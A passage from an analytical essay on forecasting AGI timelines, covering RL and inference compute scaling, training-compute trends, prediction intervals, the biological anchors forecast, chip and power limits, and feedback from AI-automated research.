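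B, which sets the steepness of the curve, was about 2 for their recipe. At that value, a model has made 1% of its total gain at a tenth of Cmid, 50% at Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid. Nearly all the improvement falls within two orders of magnitude of compute, whereas Ord's second chart shows steady gains over four. One likely reason is that the curve describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI's chart joins two models.

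Continued gains therefore depend on raising the ceiling, which Khatri and colleagues did in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one setup, far more than the 0.02 margin of error they estimated from repeated runs. Letting the model reason for longer slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute.

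In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and another on mathematics and some coding. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, but their predictions diverged when training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

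A good fit to early RL training can't show whether a plateau is near. Even the successful predictions extrapolate only about two- or threefold in compute, while a forecast of AGI extrapolates by several orders of magnitude.

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, extrapolated further, but for agents that play video games. They compared each pair of agents' scores on the same game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The ratings rose by 224 to 241 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute would get the higher score about four times out of five. The average game score was much harder to predict. In one game, the best model size also did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every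 reinforcement learning environment has a scaling law.

Meta also says that RL for its Muse Spark model brings "smooth, predictable gains" (Fortune, 2026). But Cheng and colleagues note that the straight-line trend Meta published is for scores on training tasks, which are weak evidence of how the model performs on other work.

### How pre-training changes the return on RL

Under the additive formula, RL is worth the same whatever model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where it was practical to vary both pre-training and RL. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them with RL on puzzles with a known best move.

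Models with more pre-training started RL at a higher level and improved faster. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, so b in the formula grows with P.

For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL also rose, from 5% to 32%, as total compute grew, so no fixed share, such as the 25% that Ord's rates imply, can be right at every scale. The researchers saw the same link between pre-training and RL gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. Both tests are tiny by frontier standards, and neither shows how long the slope can keep rising.

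Researchers also disagree about what RL adds. Some think it mostly makes a model choose more reliably among methods it already knows, and Cheng and colleagues found some support for this view. After RL, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24. On several mathematics benchmarks, it solved more problems than the original model when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had 1,024.

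On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Shen and colleagues also found that RL on hard chess puzzles could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before.

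Whether gains from RL transfer to other kinds of work matters more for an AGI forecast than this dispute does. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A tenfold increase in RL compute may therefore produce a narrower improvement than the same increase in pre-training compute, even when both raise a mathematics benchmark score equally.

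### Inference budgets and measured capability

Whoever runs a test partly determines how much inference compute a model uses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger inference budgets than usual. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the trials they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

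| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
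| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These gains are much smaller than the ones Ord relied on. On AIME, accuracy rose by about 30 points per tenfold increase in inference, compared with about 12 points here on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam and almost nothing on HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems. The two software benchmarks show little because the budget did not double. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit.

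The value of c therefore depends on both the task and the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget would understate the progress between these generations. An analyst who tested older models at small budgets and newer ones at large budgets would overstate it by crediting training with gains that came from inference.

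The study also gave every generation the same budget, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the newer models' gains. Newer generations solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, one of which was a set of hacking challenges. They were also more consistent on five of the benchmarks and needed fewer tokens on four.

The scores are generous, however, because a task counted as solved if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with feedback on whether an answer was right, but 9 points without that feedback, which is usually unavailable when people use the model for real work.

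### Frontier training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models grew fivefold per year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That rate describes the largest training runs, which often didn't produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

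GPT-5 is the clearest departure from the trend in training compute. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, though the exact figures are uncertain.

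Epoch AI explains the reversal by cost. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, so they could triple post-training compute while adding almost nothing to the total cost. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that reasoning techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold, though the figure varies by benchmark. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what had taken $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training. At Ord's rates, making answers 30 times as long would be enough to produce the whole saving, so part of the cost may have moved from training to inference.

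OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks to do so under pressure from competitors.

For the best models, earlier figures support Epoch AI's remark that capability had risen without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 did about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, or near 10^26 FLOP, which is five times what GPT-4 used. It scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute found within the Llama families, five times the compute accounts for only 5 to 8 of those points. The remark does not hold for the largest models, since Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

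It doesn't hold for all the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. If software improves through experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, compute contributed more to progress than one would estimate from final training runs alone.

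### Whether pre-training stopped paying off

Some people concluded from GPT-4.5 that pre-training had stalled. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, a forum post, points out that the model used nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but disappointed many users, and that OpenAI soon announced it would remove the model from its API. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

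A commenter on Ord's work replied that the returns hadn't worsened, since GPT-4.5 had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, and that OpenAI had merely found a cheaper way to improve its models. Ord answered that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 so much that researchers needed new benchmarks, and that nothing similar had happened with GPT-4.5. He agreed that loss was probably still falling as predicted, but thought that models were now learning less of value from the extra text.

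tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, checked this with eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. A line through them predicted how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. But the Llama 3.1 models, which belong to this group, have an unusually shallow slope, which makes the prediction easy to beat. GPT-4.5 also had two years of better software behind it.

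Vladimir Nesov, replying to the forum post, argued that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong models. Its recent rivals had probably used more compute than the original GPT-4, so GPT-4.5's compute advantage was closer to threefold. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, three times the compute lengthens the time horizon by only about 65%, which is less than the uncertainty in many single measurements. GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether pre-training stopped working.

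Epoch AI expected growth to resume, with GPT-6 trained on more compute than GPT-4.5. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, suggests that this began in late 2025. It names Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as likely the first models both notably larger than GPT-4 and trained with up-to-date methods. But this is an inference from outside the companies. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still Grok 4's, so no public figure shows how much compute the leading models of 2026 used.

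### A one-off shift or a lasting change of slope

The growth of RL may be a one-off shift, because RL compute could grow much faster than total compute only while it was a small share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that such growth could hardly last much more than another year.

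Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. At his rates, this growth is worth a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, which lengthens the time horizon about eightfold at Whitfill and colleagues' slope. Horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, whereas compute and software growth at their older rates would have lengthened them about 3.5-fold a year. Over two years, the difference also comes to a factor of about eight.

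The close match is partly luck, since all of these inputs are rough. It also leaves none of the improvement to be explained by longer answers, which Ord considers the larger source. Still, it shows that a temporary catch-up was big enough to produce the fast years without any lasting change in slope.

The frontier moved ahead of its trend in November 2026, although progress should have slowed once RL caught up if that were the whole explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. Either something else, such as better software, has since driven progress, or some companies' RL spending had more room to grow than Grok 4's chart indicated.

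The evidence for a lasting change comes mostly from interactions between pre-training, RL and inference compute. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, more pre-training made RL more effective. Khatri and colleagues found that RL performance had a higher ceiling in a larger model, and newer models on FrontierMath made better use of large inference budgets. If these effects hold at the frontier, each tenfold increase in total compute will keep adding more capability than it did when developers scaled pre-training alone. But the RL experiments cover small models and tasks with checkable answers, and none of them tracks a frontier developer scaling all three inputs.

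The evidence therefore supports a one-off gain better than a permanently steeper slope. The choice between them matters little for a nearby threshold but more for a distant one. In the first worked example of an AGI date, the threshold was a training run of 10^31 FLOP and the wait was 6.2 years. A one-off gain worth a tenfold increase in compute shortens that wait to 4.6 years, and so does a slope that is a third steeper from now on. For a threshold of 10^35 FLOP, the one-off gain shortens the wait from 12.3 years to 10.8, and the steeper slope shortens it to 9.2.

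## How far the fits can be extrapolated

The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Thresholds of 10^31 and 10^35 FLOP are 4.3 and 8.3 orders of magnitude larger. A standard statistical formula gives the uncertainty of a fitted line at such distances, but it covers only some of the ways a forecast can fail.

### What a prediction interval includes

A prediction interval is the range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability. For a straight line fitted to capability against the logarithm of compute, it is:

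prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here x is the logarithm of the new model's compute, x̄ is the average of that logarithm over the n models in the data, and s is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line. Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between the models' x values and x̄, so it is large when the data cover a wide range of compute. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t is about 2 with many models and about 2.8 with six models.

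Under the square root, the 1 represents the ordinary scatter of individual models, and 1/n represents uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term represents uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

Suppose six models, trained with 10^21, 10^22 and so on up to 10^26 FLOP, have time horizons of 1 second, 2 seconds, 27 seconds, 2.2 minutes, 4 minutes and 56 minutes. A line fitted to the base-10 logarithms of compute and time horizon has a slope of 0.70, about the same as in the real pooled data, and a residual standard error, s, of 0.25.

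| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted horizon | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40 minutes | 6 minutes to 4.7 hours |
| 10^27 | 3.4 hours | 23 minutes to 29 hours |
| 10^29 | 85 hours | 6 to 1,260 hours |
| 10^31 | 2,150 hours | 78 to 59,000 hours |

At 10^31 FLOP, the interval runs from two working weeks to 30 working years. These invented data also have unusually little scatter, with an R² of 0.97 compared with 0.73 for the real pooled line.

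To get a date, the forecaster finds the compute at which the line and the edges of the interval reach the threshold. For tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, the line reaches it at 10^29.4 FLOP and the edges at 10^27.9 and 10^31.6. If today's largest run used 10^27 FLOP and compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the line reaches the threshold in 3.7 years, with a range from 1.4 to 7.1.

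More data would narrow the interval but would not make the forecast reliable. With sixty models that had the same scatter and covered the same range of compute, the lower end of the interval at 10^31 FLOP would rise from 78 hours to about 570. But if the slope fell to 0.454 beyond 10^26 FLOP, the horizon at 10^31 would be only about 120 hours, far below the interval. The formula for the interval assumes that one straight line holds at every level of compute, so it leaves out the risk that the slope changes. Forecasts made years ago give some idea of how large that risk is.

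### Why the biological anchors forecast came out late

Cotra's 2020 model used a compute target based on biology but calculated the date as one would with a fitted line, by dividing the gap in compute by a growth rate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model's inputs with what happened after 2020. The target was about twelve orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3. Epoch AI lists the model's median date as 2052.

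According to the post, the model predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but left out the trend towards longer training runs, so raw compute grew somewhat faster than expected, at 3.6-fold a year. The larger error was in software progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year. In the later data, which John Crox took from Epoch AI for a 2025 review, it was 200%.

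The effect of each error is easy to see with constant growth over twelve orders of magnitude, starting in mid-2020:

| Inputs | Growth of effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As expected in 2020 | 3.6-fold a year | 2042 |
| Only raw compute corrected | 4.7-fold a year | 2038 |
| Only software progress corrected | 8.3-fold a year | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold a year | 2032 |

Software progress moves the date by more than eight years, and raw compute moves it by less than four. The published median of 2052 is a decade later than the date in the first row and corresponds to average growth of only 2.4-fold a year. Either the model assumed that growth would slow in later decades, or the 3.6-fold figure overstates the growth Cotra expected.

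Cotra's estimate of software progress came mainly from a 2020 study of six image classifiers. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required fell about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. Even the study's rate would have given a date of about 2038 in this calculation. Alexander argues the study's rate was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress on hard tasks is faster.

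The biological estimates that gave the model its name mattered much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned early on that the complicated model depended on one or two parameters, and pointed out that little research had gone into the software estimate.

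In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, mostly for other reasons. Most importantly, she lowered the threshold from automating most remote work to automating AI research. She also raised her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold, which is equivalent to about 1.8 years of growth at 3.6-fold per year.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that one bad parameter ruined the forecast. If so many other inputs could reasonably change, the reader argued, social pressure towards a respectable date might have shaped the original choices. Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the input for software progress because she had used the only suitable study at the time. Neither explanation is easy to test, but the reader's point applies to any forecast whose author can see the result while choosing several uncertain inputs.

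The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research attributed this to the model's use of single values for chip prices and software efficiency, which left uncertainty about growth out of the result.

Nobody has built AGI yet, so "late" here means late compared with current forecasts. Crox's recalculation with the newer inputs gives 2030, which is equally untested. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because it prevents anyone from checking whether forecasters' stated probabilities are reliable.

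### Two tests over shorter periods

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale by fitting a line to the frontier models released before September 2024 and extending it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the progress that followed. They had chosen that cut-off as the worst possible moment to make a forecast. Every model that advanced the frontier after it was a reasoning model.

A small error under those conditions is encouraging for forecasts of about a year, but it is much weaker evidence for longer ones, because the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows with time. If the pace doubles just after the forecast, the line falls behind by one year of progress at the old pace after one year, and by five years of it after five.

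Their own October 2025 forecast can now be partly checked. They expected the frontier to rise by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and to reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. That path converts to about 167 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, roughly half a year ahead of the forecast, which makes this the second underestimate in a row. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has added benchmarks to the index since 2025.

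The paper translates the 2028 forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks if every hour of the week counts, but nearly a year of full-time work. A forecaster who takes "17 weeks" to mean working weeks would therefore greatly underestimate the predicted horizon.

### A forecast in which compute growth slows

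Both tests cover years in which training compute kept growing quickly. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if it stopped doing so. Their model begins with two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, and the growth of software efficiency, A, depends on experimental compute, E:

yearly growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^φ

More experimental compute speeds up software progress, while the division by A^φ means that new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Software can grow at a steady rate only if A^φ rises as fast as E^λ, so its growth rate settles at λ/φ times that of experimental compute. At the rate compute has grown, most of this adjustment takes only months.

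If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the company's research compute, the result is:

growth of horizon = β × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of research compute

Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so β, the return on training compute, must have been constant too. The growth of horizons is then proportional to the growth of research compute. With β at 0.454 and λ/φ estimated at 0.95 for OpenAI, ten times the research compute makes horizons about 7.7 times as long.

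The paper turns this into dates by measuring the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth in OpenAI's history and applying it to the company's spending projections, as reported by The Information. These projections imply that OpenAI's compute will grow at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The paper assumes that growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate.

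One-month tasks at 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The difference arises because a slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it begins:

delay = years remaining at the old pace × (old pace / new pace − 1)

On these rounded dates, the 50% milestone is about one year away at the old pace when compute growth slows in 2028. A four-year delay therefore implies that progress afterwards is about a fifth as fast. At that pace, a milestone two years away would come eight years late. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are closer, so they are delayed by only two years.

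The delays are longer if the return on compute declines with scale, as it may in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 data. One-week tasks would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

The weakest premise is that growth is constant. Progress seems to have sped up in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, so the ratio between the two has probably changed. If it has, the argument that β must be constant no longer holds.

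The change in doubling time greatly affects the dates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, which is 6.2 doublings short of one working month. Closing that gap would take until March 2029 at the model's seven-month doubling time, but only until September 2027 at the four-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues saw from 2024 onwards. The earlier date falls before the projected slowdown begins, so the four-year delay disappears. Reaching 80% reliability would take two to three more doublings, which at the four-month rate puts the date in 2028, close to the start of the slowdown.

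The model remains useful for more distant milestones. A forecaster who accepts the faster recent pace still has to explain how that pace would continue after compute growth slows.

### Extending a line over time instead

Some forecasters would ignore compute and extend the trend in time horizons by date. In the task-length post, release date fitted the horizons better than training compute did. Moore's law is the usual precedent. Chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, and a forecaster in 1990 who based predictions of chip progress on industry investment might well have done worse than one who simply extended the trend. Some improvements become harder over time and others easier, and these changes can roughly cancel out.

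Alexander defends this kind of extrapolation in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that if progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it, or faster, there is about a two-thirds chance of AGI within five to ten years. A critic answered that this ignores the possibility that the current approach fails altogether, which could add decades. Alexander's three cases include slower progress, but he assumes equal odds rather than deriving them from data.

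Chips may also be a poor guide, because their costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, whereas a scaling law relates a model's ability to the resources used to train it. More importantly, a line over time and a line over compute give similar forecasts as long as compute grows steadily. They differ most after a slowdown, but the record of time horizons since 2019 contains no long slowdown in compute that could be used to compare them. For the next year or two, the line over time is simpler and doesn't rely on uncertain estimates of compute. Beyond that, the choice depends on whether chip supply can sustain the growth in compute.

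### Limits on chips, money and power

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and could reflect a gap between chip generations, as NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

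This figure measures new capacity. The total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. But when additions grow at a constant rate, growth in the total gradually approaches that rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows this slowdown, with the total growing 2.6-fold in the latest year.

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the supply of chips. That is possible only while the leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips or devote more of their own chips to a single training run.

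Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much room frontier labs have to increase their share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in about three years.

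Anthropic's spending on compute is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing every year. Companies could also move compute from experiments to training. If training uses a tenth of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one version of their model, moving all the rest to training could make a run at most ten times larger, which equals 1.5 years of growth. That would leave no compute for the experiments that improve software.

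If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year until the end of 2028 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, a run of 10^31 FLOP is expected in late 2035, 8.8 years away. If the 4.5-fold growth continued throughout, the run would be expected in early 2033, 6.2 years away. The task-length post treated 10^31 FLOP as an optimistic hardware ceiling.

Funding may limit the growth of training compute before chip supply does. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have taken most of the existing supply, quadrupling their compute each year would require investment to more than double each year, even with cheaper chips. Annual doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending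 at five of the largest investors was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

Electricity demand rises more slowly than compute because newer chips are more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, so efficiency improved by about a third. AI computing worldwide draws about as much power as New York State does at its peak, which Epoch AI puts at around 31 gigawatts. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves at OpenAI's rate, demand reaches about 200 gigawatts after three years.

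The capacity of the largest data centre matters too, because a training job is easier to run at one site. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is also slower than the growth of the largest training runs, so future runs may have to last longer or use several sites.

Progress can continue despite these limits, because the stock of chips keeps growing for years even with flat investment, and companies can still improve their software. But a forecaster who extends fivefold growth into the 2030s is predicting an enormous economic expansion as well as better AI, and should explain where the money would come from.

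### Which level counts as AGI

Even a perfect forecast of compute and capability wouldn't settle which capability score counts as AGI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear what a score of 3 means. People can compare it with past jumps between familiar models, but their impressions of those jumps also depend on speed and price, which the score leaves out. The score also covers only the tested tasks, so it can't be used to tell which untested ones an employer would need.

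A task length is easier to picture, but forecasters disagree about which length is enough. Astral Codex Ten argues that horizons of several years are unnecessary, because people can usually split long projects into shorter tasks. An employee who stays at an AI company for less than a year can still do valuable research there. The post cites a guess by the AI Futures team that serious self-improvement would begin at horizons between a few weeks and a few months.

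Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that more work will remain after that point. With horizons doubling every 170 days, it projects that AI will do one-month tasks at 80% reliability in four years, in 2029. It then adds about two years before AI can do all research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half before AI can do all AI research. The forecast for AGI is therefore 2029 if one-month tasks count as AGI, and late 2031 to early 2033 if AGI requires fully automated AI research.

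Those gaps are judgments, and they already include some help from AI. Hong's tests of real work support the general caution. Redwood Research also thinks that time horizons will mean little beyond one month at 80% reliability, the range where forecasters most want to use them, because the link between task length and practical usefulness will become less predictable.

A slowdown makes the choice of threshold more important. Going from one-month to one-year tasks takes 3.6 doublings, so the higher threshold adds about two years to the forecast if each doubling takes seven months, and more than ten years at a fifth of that pace. Two forecasters who agree on every trend could therefore differ by a decade because they chose different thresholds.

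Surveys have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a definition without changing its meaning shifts experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years. AI systems are also already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so "as capable as a human" may never describe them well. Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting something narrower, such as when AI will complete software projects of several weeks without help.

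### If AI speeds up its own research

Every fit to past models describes progress made mostly by human researchers. If AI systems take over that work, better software will mean more or better researchers, who will improve the software further. According to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the biological anchors model added this kind of feedback, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

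Whether such feedback keeps accelerating depends on a ratio that already appears in the slowdown model. Suppose that research needs only labour, that AI supplies all of it and that the supply grows in proportion to software efficiency A. The formula for software progress then becomes:

yearly growth of A ∝ A^λ / A^φ

If λ/φ is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next come faster, even with a fixed stock of chips. If it is less than 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of researchers, and progress slows. Epoch AI finds that published estimates of this ratio fall on both sides of 1.

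Those who expect a compute bottleneck answer that researchers also need chips for experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues combine labour and experimental compute, using an estimate that labour accounts for 0.67 of research input at OpenAI and compute for 0.33. With experimental compute fixed, progress accelerates only if 0.67 × λ/φ is greater than 1. Their estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ gives 0.64, so the feedback would fade.

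Feedback from AI doing research could still speed up progress considerably while chips remain plentiful. If AI did all the research labour, and its supply grew with both software and compute, the same values would make software improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, on a logarithmic scale. Without the feedback, and with labour growing as fast as compute, software would improve 0.95 times as fast. The feedback would therefore make time horizons grow about 85% faster for the same growth in compute. A forecast that leaves out this feedback can be badly wrong even without runaway acceleration.

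These conclusions are sensitive to the rate of past software progress. Epoch AI notes that some analyses of feedback assume threefold progress a year, well below its best guess of tenfold. For the same research effort, replacing threefold with tenfold roughly doubles λ/φ. If the 0.95 estimate relies on the lower rate, the corrected value is about 2, and 0.67 × 2 exceeds 1 even with fixed experimental compute.

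Scale-dependent innovations have the opposite effect, because they bring further gains only when training compute grows. Automated researchers might get around this limit by designing better experiments or finding methods that work at small scale. Epoch AI considers the bottleneck argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and leaves the net effect open.

Recent data show that AI companies are using far more AI in research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has been doubling roughly every month. This doesn't prove that research has become more productive, since the agents may be doing work of little value. METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence that AI assistance already speeds up progress, but it can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout.

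Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting forecasts with long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Frontier companies can best measure that share, but they may be reluctant to publish it because of competition and the risk of regulation.
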